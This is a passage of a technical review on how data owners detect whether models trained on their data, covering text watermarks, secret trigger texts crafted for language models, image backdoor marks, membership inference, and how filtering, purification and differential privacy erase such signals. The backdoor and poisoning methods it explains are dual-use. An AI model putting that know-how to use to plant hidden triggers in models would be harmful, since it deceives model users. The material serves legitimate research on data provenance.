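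If the archive has access to the model's predictions, it can feed its own marked articles through the model. At each position it looks up the green list for the two preceding tokens and checks whether the model's predicted next token is on it. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and the model never trained on marked text, the number of green predictions among N follows a binomial distribution:

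p-value = Pr[Binomial(N, γ) ≥ observed green predictions]

With γ = 0.25 and a million predictions, the archive would expect 250,000 to be green, with a standard deviation of 433. If it counted 252,000, the green share would be only 25.2% instead of 25%, but the p-value would be about 0.000002.

The calculation is valid only if the archive counts each combination of two tokens and a prediction once. Otherwise, a common phrase that happens to be green could change the result by itself. The archive must also skip any prediction that follows a pair of tokens already seen in the passage, because the model may be copying what followed the pair the first time.

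Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. When 5% of this text carried the watermark, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵. The result depended on how well the owner knew which texts the trainer had used. The p-value was typically around 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the owner's test texts were in the training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% were. Owners who see only the model's answers can prompt it with marked text and score what it writes, but access to the model's predictions improved detection by orders of magnitude. A single publisher would supply far less than 5% of the text used in a large model's initial training.

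In 2025 Sander and others applied the same watermark to benchmark questions. According to Rastogi and colleagues, that test checks whether the trained model is biased towards green tokens, whereas STAMP compares public and private versions.

### A secret that is not in the text

The marks described so far all appear in the published data, even if only as a tendency. *Winter Soldier* applies the idea behind data taggants to text. The owner teaches the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt without publishing either.

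The owner draws the secret prompt and its answer at random from the model's vocabulary. In the experiments, the prompt had 256 tokens and the answer had one to ten. A program then searches for texts that would change a model's weights in much the same way as training on the secret would. In a photograph, this search can adjust each pixel slightly, but it can't turn one token into another by small steps. The program therefore works with a mixture of possible tokens at each position, gradually adjusts the proportions, and draws actual tokens from the mixture at the end.

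To test a model, the owner submits the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret answer is among the model's ℓ most likely next tokens. The p-value follows from the number of hits, as with data taggants. With ℓ = 20 and the vocabulary of 49,136 tokens used in the experiments, a model that was not trained on the owner's data has about a 0.04% chance of a hit on each token. Four hits among 20 secret tokens would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

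The team trained models from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% came from the crafted texts. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the p-value was about 10⁻⁵⁵. With five-token answers, this model had every secret token among its top 20 predictions, compared with 80% for a 360-million-parameter model and 20% for a 135-million-parameter one. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these figures. The mark partly survived when the trainer and owner used different tokenizers, with a hit rate of 59%. The exact p-value no longer holds in that case, because tokens drawn at random from the owner's vocabulary are not a random draw from the trainer's.

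The crafted texts are gibberish, and an earlier version of the paper reports that a standard quality filter flagged all of them. Its printed example contains fragments of the secret, such as "Hop Walter", so the texts leave out the full sequence but not every part of it. The test also requires access to the model's 20 most likely tokens at each step.

### Owners with only a few texts

Most of these marks suit an organisation with hundreds of documents. Wu and Cao (2026), in *SLIM*, wanted one for a person who has written a handful of posts or emails and sees only the model's answers. Their mark makes the model unsure of itself at one chosen point:

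1. The owner picks an unusual text and splits it about a fifth of the way through, two words before the end of a sentence.
2. A language model rewords the opening 16 to 64 times and writes a different continuation for each version. The owner publishes all of them.
3. A model trained on these texts has learned many conflicting continuations for what is nearly the same opening.
4. The owner submits the original opening 60 times and measures how similar the first three words of the answers are to one another. The owner then does the same with the last three words of the opening removed, where the model should behave normally.

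A t statistic compares the two sets of similarities. Sixty answers make 1,770 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so the owner can't convert the statistic into a p-value in the usual way. Instead, the owner has to compare it with the result for the same model before fine-tuning, or for unmarked texts.

Wu and Cao fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 500,000 scientific abstracts. For marked texts with 16 variants, the test statistic fell by well over 40 compared with the original model, while for unmarked texts it hardly changed. The drop still exceeded 40 after further fine-tuning, though in one case only just, at 46. Without the original model for comparison, the test clearly distinguished three marked texts from 60 unmarked ones when it used 64 variants.

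These are small numbers of texts, and the mark left no detectable signal in a model with 1 billion parameters. The test also involves no random choice between alternatives, so nothing limits the risk that a particular opening produces uncertain predictions in a model that was not trained on the marked texts. An owner with ten emails to protect must also add at least 16 invented emails for each one they mark.

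### What a mark costs its owner

Repetition gives the strongest signal for the least effort, but a curator's software looks for exact repeats first. Rewording avoids exact repeats and spreads the signal across so many documents that no single one reveals it, but the owner needs several hundred documents and must reword every one. In a small trial by Rastogi and colleagues, scientists judged reworded versions of 40 of their own abstracts. They preferred the new version in four cases, accepted it in 24, wanted minor edits in 11 and major edits in one. A publisher with 40,000 articles could not ask every author to check the rewording, and at that rate about 12,000 articles would need edits.

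Marks that keep the words and change only the underlying character codes can also cause problems. A reader who searches the archive for "election" may not find the word if one of its letters is Cyrillic, and other software has similar trouble. When Rastogi and colleagues put lookalike letters into TriviaQA, a Llama 3 model's score fell from 68.9 to 44.3. The model scored 66.3 on the reworded version.

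Some owners can't accept even a small change. A newspaper may reword its reporter's sentences but not a minister's statement, so an article that is mostly quotations has few words that can differ between two versions. A historical archive has to preserve the original wording, and the exact wording of a poem or a statute matters too. Invisible characters leave the wording intact but alter the underlying file, which Li and colleagues concede may be unacceptable for official electronic documents. If a court signs its judgments digitally, for example, a marked copy would no longer match the signature.

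These owners can still hide a random string in the web page around a document, such as a court judgment, but the string is lost when someone downloads the document and republishes it elsewhere.

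## Marking and membership inference compared

In July 2026 Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried passive tests and marks on the same language models. The passive tests were much better at identifying which models had trained on the data. But they relied on held-out texts or comparison models that few owners have, and they did not limit the risk of a false accusation.

### One set of documents, two kinds of test

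The team used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 1,500 invented documents, such as news reports about events that never happened. They split the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, each representing one owner's data. A language model then reworded the documents using the green-list watermark described earlier, with a different secret key for each group.

They then trained models in pairs, one on the marked version of some groups and the other on the original wording, in each case mixed with ordinary web text. Each run used 131 million tokens and made between 1 and 16 passes over the groups. One owner's marked text made up between 0.05% of the training data (about 94 documents, seen once) and 6.3% (750 documents, seen 16 times).

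To look for a mark, the team counted a model's green predictions on the marked documents. The twin trained on the original wording was the negative case. For the passive tests, they compared models trained on a group's original wording with models that were not.

### Ranking the owner's key

The binomial formula given earlier for this watermark assumes that predictions are independent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found signs that the model, the documents and the key can interact in ways that break this assumption, even after the tester removes repeated contexts. Chance variation can then be larger than the formula allows. In the earlier example, 252,000 green predictions, against 250,000 expected by chance, had a p-value of about 0.000002. If the true standard deviation were three times as large, the same count would have a p-value of about 0.06.

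They replaced the formula with a ranking, much like the one for random codes on web pages:

1. The owner draws a key at random from a very large set and marks the documents with it.
2. When testing a model, the owner draws M − 1 further keys that nobody has used for marking.
3. The owner computes the green count under all M keys, for the same documents and the same predictions.
4. If the owner's key has the r-th highest count, the p-value is r/M.

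The extra keys add little work because they change only which predictions count as green, so the owner doesn't have to query the model again. The team used a million keys, so the lowest possible p-value was one in a million.

Across many keys, the p-values on models that had not trained on the marks were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. But one of the two keys in the two-group runs gave high counts even on models that had never seen its mark. The false positive rate is an average over the keys an owner might have drawn, so an owner with such a "warm" key could accuse several innocent companies in a row. The owner's key also isn't quite interchangeable with the others, because it alone shaped the documents that the model reads.

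Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to test keys on similar models and choose one that produces little signal. Choosing a key this way before publication favours the accused company, though a key that produces little signal on today's models may produce more on later ones.

### Passive tests detect more

The table gives the AUC for the smaller groups, where the team had the most trials:

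| Documents per owner | Passes | Mark | Loss | Reference models (RMIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 94 | 4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 94 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 188 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 188 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 188 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The loss was a poor test for individual documents. With 94 documents and one pass, its AUC was 0.60, but pooling the documents raised the AUC to 0.98. Unlike the other passive tests, LiRA did worse than guessing in most of the four-group runs, where it had too few reference models.

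The mark was easier to detect when the detector read the documents in the same 4,096-token blocks that the model had trained on. For 188 documents and one pass, this raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.88. An outside owner wouldn't know how the trainer had joined the documents.

These results make the passive tests look better than they would in practice, because the researchers had models trained with and without each group. The archive has only one suspect model, which is why Zhang and colleagues reject passive tests as proof. Using invented documents also made testing easier, because real news overlaps with other training texts and other people comment on it.

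An owner can also combine marking with membership inference. The two-version method of Huang, Gong and Reiter uses the loss, the more sensitive signal, and still gives a valid p-value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not include such a test. It would probably be less sensitive than their loss test, because training on one version of a text also lowers the loss on a close paraphrase.

### With ten billion training tokens

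A second set of runs diluted the documents much further, in about 10.5 billion tokens. The team used two groups of 750 documents and inserted them once, at one of four points, or 4, 8 or 16 times. Each group's share of the training data ran from 0.005% to 0.077%. Some runs continued the training of the finished Qwen model and others started from random weights. The typical p-values for the mark were:

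| Passes | Continued training | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.0002 to 0.007 | 0.000001 (the minimum) |

The figures for continued training look better than they are, because the warm key also gave high counts on the unmarked twins. After eight passes, the p-values in that column still didn't reliably separate marked models from unmarked ones. The results for training from scratch roughly match those of *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, a 2025 study by Sander and others, which also trained models of similar size from scratch, on 10 billion tokens.

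The loss test separated the models perfectly in nine of the ten insertion schedules, both from scratch and in continued training. But each schedule had only two models of each kind, and a useless test would separate four models perfectly by chance one time in six. Luck is unlikely to explain nine successes out of ten, but the runs shared the same documents, so they are not independent.

The mark was undetectable after one pass through the training data, and large models are usually trained for only one pass. To detect the mark, the archive would need its marked articles to appear several times in the data, for instance through reprints.

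### Marks compared with one another

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang compared several text marks, including their own. In their method, the data owner draws 250 random pairs of words that are common in the collection and has a language model edit the texts so that the words in each pair occur together more often. To test a model, the owner has it write 20,000 short texts and checks whether the secret pairs occur together more often than other pairs. Because the pairs are drawn at random, the test has an exact limit on its false positive rate.

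When four models were fine-tuned on 1,000 marked benchmark questions at a time, the word-pair test found the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% threshold. The mark from *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which an owner can also detect from a model's answers, succeeded in 36 runs. The green-list mark succeeded in 10 when the tester could see only generated text. The comparison somewhat favoured the word pairs, because GPT-5 edited the texts for them, while a much smaller model reworded the texts for the other marks, which need control over each word choice that GPT-5's interface doesn't offer. When the marked questions made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, the word pairs were still detectable in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones.

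They also found a fault in STAMP, the test by Rastogi and colleagues that compares a model's perplexity on public and private rewordings. On a model that had not trained on the data, a 5% threshold gave false positives for up to 15.8% of randomly drawn sets of keys. Some keys produce text that is slightly easier to predict. If the public version uses such a key, the perplexity differences for all the documents are biased in the same direction. Randomly choosing the public version separately for each document should largely remove the problem.

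For image classifiers, the best marks beat passive tests. On a dataset of small images, Du and colleagues found that a trigger with changed labels was right up to 96.9% of the time, against 82.4% for the best passive test. Triggers with correct labels did little better than the passive test. A trigger with changed labels trains the classifier to give a response it would not otherwise give, whereas a green list only slightly shifts a language model's choices. However, the best mark also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 91% to 83%.

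*DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 image marks. With 1% of a 50,000-picture collection marked, nine of the ten marks for classifiers passed every trial. With 0.1% marked, or 50 pictures, seven of the ten failed every trial, and the three that still worked were all backdoors. Marks worked less well on image generators. The main experiment fine-tuned a generator on Pokémon pictures. Six of the ten marks that give a yes-or-no result worked with 10% of the pictures marked, and none worked with 2%.

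Some marks also produced false accusations when several owners used the same method. The worst case was the untargeted backdoor by Li, Bai and colleagues. After a classifier had trained on five owners' marked pictures, the trigger of another owner, whose pictures were not in the training data, gave a positive result on 85% of test pictures. The figure was 7% when the training data contained only one owner's marks. Ren and colleagues suspect that the classifier learned what the triggers had in common and responded erratically to anything similar.

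### The methods side by side

No method works best in every setting. *Watershed*, a benchmark of both marks and membership inference for language models, also found that effectiveness varied with the task and the stage of development. The amounts of data below come from experiments on very different models, so they are rough guides.

| Method | Must the owner act before publication? | Is the data altered? | Access to the model | Is the false positive rate controlled? | Data needed |
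|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | No | No | Token probabilities | No | One text, but close to guessing after one pass |
| Dataset inference | Only to keep back matching texts | No | Token probabilities | Only if the held-out texts match | 100 to 1,000 texts, plus held-out ones |
| Extraction | No | No | Answers | Roughly, for long passages | One text, usually a widely copied one |
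| Random string | Yes | String added | Token probabilities | Yes | About 100 documents or more |
| Two versions and a coin flip | Yes | Reworded, or pixels changed | Token probabilities for text; labels can be enough for images | Yes | Hundreds of items in fine-tuning |
| STAMP | Yes | Reworded | Token probabilities | Not reliably | About 600 short texts |
| Green list with ranked keys | Yes | Reworded | Top prediction at each position | On average over keys | About 100 documents, seen eight times |
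| Word pairs | Yes | Lightly edited | Answers | Yes | 1,000 short texts in fine-tuning |
| Invisible characters | Yes | Characters added | Answers | Yes, but p is at least 0.01 | 50 documents in fine-tuning |
| Conflicting continuations | Yes | Reworded versions added | Answers | No | A few texts, with 16 to 64 versions of each |
| Radioactive images | Yes | Pixels changed | Weights | Yes | 1% of a large collection with many classes |
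| Backdoor in images | Yes | Trigger added, labels often changed | Labels or probabilities | No | 0.1% to 1% of the training set |
| Data taggants | Yes | Pixels changed | Top ten labels | Yes | 0.1% of a large collection |

### Which owner can use which method

Owners whose data is already public, like the archive with its back catalogue, can use only the passive tests in the first three rows. If the company hides token probabilities, the archive can still try extraction or a multiple-choice quiz like the one used on the O'Reilly books.

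For new articles, the choice depends on what the company is likely to do with them. If the archive expects a company to fine-tune a chatbot on them, it can use word pairs or invisible characters and test for them using the chatbot's answers alone. Neither method has been shown to work for a large model's initial training. For that, adding a random string to every page takes the least effort, and a publisher willing to reword its articles would probably do better by choosing between two versions of each with a coin flip than by using a green list. The random-string and two-version tests both require token probabilities, so the archive may have to wait for a court to order access.

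Companies that license labelled photographs for training classifiers have better options. They can use data taggants if the service returns its top ten labels, or radioactive marks if the weights are public. Both methods limit the risk of a false accusation.

Individuals have the fewest options. Wu and Cao point out that one person supplies a tiny share of the training data, and that earlier marks fail when the owner can alter only one or a few texts. Their own mark, which uses conflicting continuations, works with a few texts but doesn't control the false positive rate. An illustrator whose pictures make up 2% of a generator's fine-tuning data could not have relied on any of the marks in Ren and colleagues' main experiment. A photo agency or hosting platform could mark its members' work jointly, but a positive result would then show only that a company had used the platform's pictures, not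 which members' pictures it had used.

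## What filtering and purification do to owners' marks

Most trainers clean their data before training, and some repair the finished model. Either step can destroy an owner's mark, even if the trainer doesn't know the mark exists. Marks differ greatly in what they survive. In the main experiment on purification, radioactive marks on images became undetectable in most models. In text, short strings and invisible characters mostly survived routine cleaning, but long repeated passages did not.

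A trainer who fears poisoning can discard suspicious examples, alter them before training, or repair the model afterwards. (Other defences, such as differential privacy, change the training procedure itself.)

### Filters that discard suspicious pictures

Suppose the archive adds a white square to a few of its flood photographs and labels them "football". A nearest-neighbour filter finds the photographs whose features are most similar to each photograph's, and discards any photograph whose label differs from that of most of these neighbours. A flood photograph's neighbours are mostly other flood photographs, so the filter would discard the marked ones. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, and *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) both warn that automatic checks can catch wrongly labelled marks. Radioactive data and data taggants keep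 the correct labels, so this filter has much less to detect.

Two other filters need a model that has already trained on the suspect data. The spectral signatures method takes the features φ(x) of every picture in a class, finds the direction v in which they vary most, and gives each picture a score:

score(x) = ((φ(x) − average φ) · v)²

The spectral signatures defence scores each picture by how far its features lie from the class average, along the direction in which the class varies most. It then discards the pictures with the highest scores. If 5% of the photographs labelled "football" actually show floods, the difference between floods and football is probably the largest variation in the class, so the floods get the highest scores. Activation clustering splits the pictures in each class into two groups by their features and treats an unusually small group as suspect.

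Both filters work best when the marked pictures in a class resemble one another and differ from the rest. Radioactive marks create a weak version of this pattern by pushing pictures of the same class in one direction. But Huang, Gong and Reiter consider such filters unsuitable for manipulated data with correct labels, because the filters rely on the labels being wrong.

Li, Bai and colleagues tried both filters on their untargeted backdoor marks, with 10% of CIFAR-10 marked. Of the pictures that spectral signatures discarded, 11% were marked in the test with random labels and 9% in the test with correct labels, about the same as if pictures had been discarded at random. Activation clustering did better, with 53% and 21%. The researchers suggest that their marked pictures are scattered across the feature space rather than clustered.

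These percentages don't show how many marks survived. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 carried marks. If 53% of the pictures discarded by activation clustering were marked, then discarding 5,000 pictures would have removed about half of the marks, while discarding 500 would have removed only about 5%.

### Altering pictures instead of discarding them

Filters that discard too many good pictures make the model less accurate. Mendata, the purification method of Huang, Gong and Reiter, keeps the suspect pictures and changes their pixels. The curator first needs a reference set that is mostly free of manipulation. It can come from a trusted source, or an imperfect detector can select it from the collected data. Mendata then looks for small changes δ to the remaining pictures that minimise

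distance(altered pictures, reference pictures) + λ · Σ ‖δ‖²

The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions of the two sets. One can picture it as the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. A small neural network estimates it by learning to tell the two sets apart. Mendata alters the pictures that this network most easily classifies as untrusted, then retrains the network and repeats. The second term in the formula keeps the changes small, although in the experiments the researchers did this by stopping early. The formula doesn't refer to any particular mark, so the curator doesn't need to know what a contributor has planted.

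The test of Mendata against data tracing used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training pictures in 100 classes. Radioactive marks were added to 10% of the pictures, with new random marks in each of 20 runs, and an 18-layer network was trained on each version. Without purification, the owner's test detected the marks in all 20 models at p < 0.05, and the models' average accuracy was 71.0%. On 50 classes from another collection, TinyImageNet, the owner's test detected the marks in 19 of 20 models.

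They then purified the data using simulated detectors of varying quality. A detector's precision is the share of its selected pictures that are unmarked, and its recall is the share of all unmarked pictures that it selects. In the tracing experiments, precision ranged from 92% to 100%. The table also gives results against a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 that altered 1% of the pictures. For those results, precision ranged from 99.1% to 100%.

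| Detector's recall | Radioactive marks detected (of 20 models) | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 20 | 71.0% | 89% | 91.9% |
| 10% | 2 to 4 | 67.5–67.6% | 3–12% | 91.2–91.6% |
| 20% | 2 to 6 | 68.3–68.6% | 2–24% | about 91.8% |
| 30% | 2 to 10 | 68.9–69.2% | 3–32% | 91.8–92.0% |

Mendata leaves its reference set unaltered, including any marked pictures, so choosing that set with a higher-recall detector could make purification less effective. When the owner's test made its 10 detections, the detector had 92% precision and 30% recall, and about 1,170 of the 5,000 marked pictures reached the model unaltered. With the same precision and 10% recall, about 390 did, and the owner's test succeeded for four models.

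Some of the remaining detections are probably due to chance, since a threshold of 0.05 gives about one false positive in 20 models. But at 10% recall, 17 of 100 models across the five detectors still tested positive, compared with about five expected by chance, so some trace of the marks seems to have survived.

The researchers simulated these detectors using their knowledge of which pictures were marked, which a real curator would not have. They also tried a real nearest-neighbour detector, which selected the pictures that best fitted their labels. With that detector, the owner's test succeeded for 2 to 7 of 20 models, and accuracy was 65.5% to 68.8%.

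Cruder methods gave the curator a worse trade-off between accuracy and detection. At 10% recall, training only on the reference set left one to three detections but cut accuracy to between 27% and 29%. Adding random noise to the untrusted pictures reduced accuracy about as much as Mendata did and left 8 to 12 detections, so the owner's test failed for about half of the models.

Purification also makes a negative result much less informative. Suppose other evidence puts the probability that a company used the archive's photographs at 50%, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test always detects use when the data has not been purified, a negative result lowers the probability to zero. If purification reduces detection to 3 cases out of 20, a negative result lowers it only to 47%. A positive result raises the probability to 75% with purification and 95% without it.

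Mendata reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when used against the backdoor, compared with about two to three and a half points when used to remove radioactive marks. It also worked against targeted poisoning of single pictures, reducing the attack's successes from 17 of 20 trials to at most 7. Both attacks used gradient matching, the technique behind data taggants, so purification could weaken taggants too. However, a taggant only needs to put a secret label among the model's top ten answers, which is easier than changing its first answer.

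Huang, Gong and Reiter found that purification still removed a fainter mark that already resembled the reference data, though it worked slightly less well. They made the mark fainter by cutting the largest permitted change in pixel values from 10 to 2 on the 255-point scale. The fainter mark was harder to detect even without purification. They tested only one tracing method, on small pictures, and left text for future work.

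### Repairing a trained model

Many marks last better if the trainer cleans only the finished model. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a common repair method, searches for a small pixel pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. If one label needs an unusually small pattern, the trainer can treat that pattern as a backdoor and train the model to ignore it. A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which may erase the mark.

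Du and colleagues tested both, along with small random noise added to the probabilities that the model returns. The table gives the share of correct verdicts from the owner's test on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pictures marked and one network design:

| Mark | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Noise on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels | 96.9% | 85.8% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
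| Patch, correct labels | 84.5% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Radioactive data | 96.0% | 87.3% | 89.8% | 87.7% |
| Untargeted, random labels | 88.4% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 84.2% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 74.9% |

Across three datasets and two network designs, radioactive data and the two backdoors with wrong labels never lost more than 11.3 percentage points. The two targeted backdoors with correct labels did much worse. Adding noise to the model's outputs reduced the owner's test result to between 49% and 56%, close to chance, in 11 of 12 cases. These backdoors' triggers probably change the model's probabilities only slightly, so a little noise hides the effect.

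Radioactive data appears to do far better in Du and colleagues' tests than in the purification experiment, but those tests used fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse, which start with a model that has already learned the mark. Purification largely prevents the model from learning it. Unlike radioactive data, a wrong label is easy to spot in the dataset but leaves a strong response in the model.

The same repair can affect two similar marks differently. Li, Bai and colleagues applied neural attention distillation to models with their two untargeted marks. This method trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been fine-tuned on clean data. The share of pictures containing the trigger that the model got wrong rose from 92% to 99% for the mark with random labels, but fell from 90% to 36% for the mark with correct labels.

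The rise to 99% may have little to do with the mark. An untargeted trigger counts as successful whenever the model gives a wrong answer. The repair had cut ordinary accuracy from 91% to 68%, so the model was wrong about a third of the time without any trigger. By the same reasoning, the second mark had almost vanished, because the repaired model also got about 23% of ordinary pictures wrong. A trainer would be unlikely to accept either model. Another method, mode connectivity repair, kept accuracy close to its original level and left success rates of 96% and 79%.

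Li, Bai and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse could recover an ordinary backdoor's trigger but produced only meaningless patterns for their untargeted marks. They concluded that the marks resist it. Yet Du and colleagues measured losses of about 12 percentage points for both marks on CIFAR-10. The extra training in the repair may weaken a mark even if the trainer never finds the trigger.

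Some services could also recognise the owner's test queries. A defence called STRIP overlays other pictures on each query and checks whether the model's answer varies. An ordinary backdoor trigger forces the same answer almost every time, so the entropy of the answers, which measures their variety, was only 0.009. The entropy was 1.5 and 1.2 for the two untargeted marks, so their queries would be harder to detect.

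Yuan and colleagues, whose video mark leaves the labels correct, report only slight losses when the trainer processes the videos, changes the training or adjusts the outputs. They tested their own method, as Li, Bai and colleagues did. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* argues that such robustness tests have generally not been rigorous enough.

### Routine cleaning of text

Developers of language models clean their text even when they aren't worried about poisoning. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of openly licensed text, lists typical steps. Its team removed non-English text and near-duplicate documents. To get rid of badly scanned pages, they also removed documents made up of improbable words.

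A filter for improbable words catches some marks much more easily than others. Suppose ordinary words have an average log-probability of −8 and an unknown word gets −20. Adding one random string to a 300-word article lowers its average only to −8.04. If lookalike letters make a third of the words unrecognisable, the average falls to −12, and the filter may discard the article. Texts that are gibberish throughout, like those of *Winter Soldier*, are the easiest to catch.

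Li, Ghozzi and colleagues tested invisible characters on reconstructions of six public cleaning pipelines, including those for C4, the Pile and FineWeb. Five removed none of the 130 characters tested, and the Pile's removed seven, so a mark that avoids those seven survives all six. Commercial companies don't publish their pipelines, which may differ. At most 20 of the 130 characters survived conversion to PDF, and only two did with one common font.

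Some of the pipelines gave marked text a lower quality score, which could lead a curator to drop the whole document. Li, Ghozzi and colleagues see this as a good outcome for an owner who didn't want the text used. That is true if every article carries a mark. If the archive marks only 1,000 of its 40,000 articles and the filter drops those, the company can train on the other 39,000 without the archive's test detecting it.

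Standard Unicode normalisation does not remove every disguised letter. It merges different encodings of the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one code or as two, but it leaves a Cyrillic "a" unchanged because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin one. Removing all non-English characters would delete the Cyrillic letter and leave a misspelled word. Li, Ghozzi and colleagues concede that a trainer who knows about invisible marks can easily remove them, and that rewriting the text with another model destroys them.

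Removing duplicates is a greater threat to marks that rely on repetition, and there are two common methods. Exact matching removes long passages that occur in more than one place, often with a minimum length of 50 tokens. Fuzzy matching compares whole documents and keeps one from each group of near-copies.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* tested three kinds of mark against both methods, in a sample of 10 million tokens of web text:

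| Mark | Exact matching | Fuzzy matching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of a 10-character random string | Removed none | Removed none |
| 25 copies of a 100-token passage | Removed about half | Removed none |
| 25 different texts about one invented fact | Removed none | Removed none |

The random string was not removed because it was far below the minimum length. Longer strings are easier to detect in the model but more likely to reach that minimum, so owners have to compromise on length. Marks with varied wording, such as the invented facts, avoid exact matching, but the same team found that models learn them slightly less well than identical ones. A third filter, designed to find deliberately planted marks, caught the random string and the repeated passage but missed the invented fact.

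Fuzzy matching missed the repeated passages because they were small parts of otherwise different documents. The method used for *FineWeb2* (2025), a web collection covering many languages, shows why. It breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 14 groups of eight hash values from them. Two documents match if all eight values agree in at least one group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that the two documents have in common, the probability of a match is

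1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The probability of a match is about 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and above 99.9% for s = 0.9. Two unrelated 300-word articles that share a 20-word passage have only about 3% of their sequences in common, so the filter will almost never match them.

If an archive marks an old article by republishing it with a random string at the end, the new page will be almost identical to the copies that crawlers collected years ago. Deduplication by fuzzy matching will keep only one version, which may be unmarked. Rewording the article thoroughly would lower the chance of a match.

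Newer methods can also catch reworded copies. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on small language models for phones and similar devices, describes a pipeline that removes exact copies and then documents that another model judges to have nearly the same meaning. The two steps together removed 11.6% of the tokens. Such a filter might remove most of the 16 to 64 reworded versions that Wu and Cao's mark requires for each text, or many of the 25 texts about one invented fact.

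Some developers may filter their training data less in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered web text gave better results than filtered text when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. If large developers stop filtering, their models will be trained on more marked pages, including those that a quality filter would now discard.

### Why unmarked data is affected too

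Membership inference tests text as it was published, with no added mark for a filter to find. A trainer can prevent the signal for an article by leaving it out of the training data, but then a negative result is correct.

Deduplication still weakens the signal, because repetition makes a text easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues found this when they trained a model for ten passes. If fifty newspapers print the archive's report and the trainer keeps one copy, the model trains on the text once per pass instead of fifty times. Deduplication also makes the model less likely to reproduce the report word for word, which makes extraction harder.

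If the remaining copy comes from another newspaper's site, a random string in the archive's own page disappears. The report's text stays in the training data, so membership inference can still work, though weakly.

### Whether removing a mark shows bad faith

A trainer can have good reasons for every step described so far. The *FineWeb2* team removes duplicates to make training more efficient and models better. *The Common Pile v0.1* and *MobileLLM-R2* also cite limiting memorisation. Reducing memorisation removes evidence an owner might want, but it also makes the model less likely to reproduce the owner's work, which matters more to many owners.

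Trainers also have a security reason to remove marks, since they usually can't tell a harmless mark from an attack. In the tracing experiment, purification lowered accuracy by two to three and a half points. A trainer might accept that loss for fear of either poisoning or detection, so the loss wouldn't show why the trainer used purification.

Other facts could point to bad faith, such as a trainer purifying only one publisher's articles, changing its cleaning after receiving a complaint, or adding a step solely to remove a mark it knew was harmless. An owner can rarely establish any of this from the model's behaviour, because the evidence is in the trainer's records.

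Li, Ghozzi and colleagues point out that removing marks causes an owner's test based on a random draw to miss real use but doesn't raise its false positive rate. Cleaning therefore doesn't put an innocent company at greater risk of a false accusation from such a test.

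## How far a few examples can move a model

A trainer can defend against poisoning by changing how the model learns, instead of cleaning its data, so that no small group of examples has much effect on the model. This hinders poisoners, who need a few examples to change what the model does, but also data owners, whose tests can detect their articles only if the articles changed something about the model. Differential privacy and partitioned training both put a mathematical limit on such changes, but the limits loosen as one party supplies more examples.

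### The limit for one article

Trainers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far any single example can move the weights in one training step, then adding random noise to the step. The guarantee concerns two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

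A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ, perhaps one in 100,000, allows for rare exceptions. If both were zero, the two sets would produce exactly the same mix of models, and nobody could learn anything about the extra example from the model.

Now let D contain one of the archive's match reports, let D′ be the same set without it, and let S be all the models on which the archive's test comes out positive. The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

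true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues state this limit in *That which we call private* (2019). It applies to every test, marked or passive, even if the tester has the weights and unlimited computing power. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect the report at most about 2.7% of the time.

A positive result is also weak evidence under such a guarantee. Leaving δ aside, it can multiply the odds that the company used the report by at most e^ε. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises to at most 1/(1 + e^−ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (2024) derives this formula. The test in the earlier example multiplied even odds by eight, which raised the probability to 89%.

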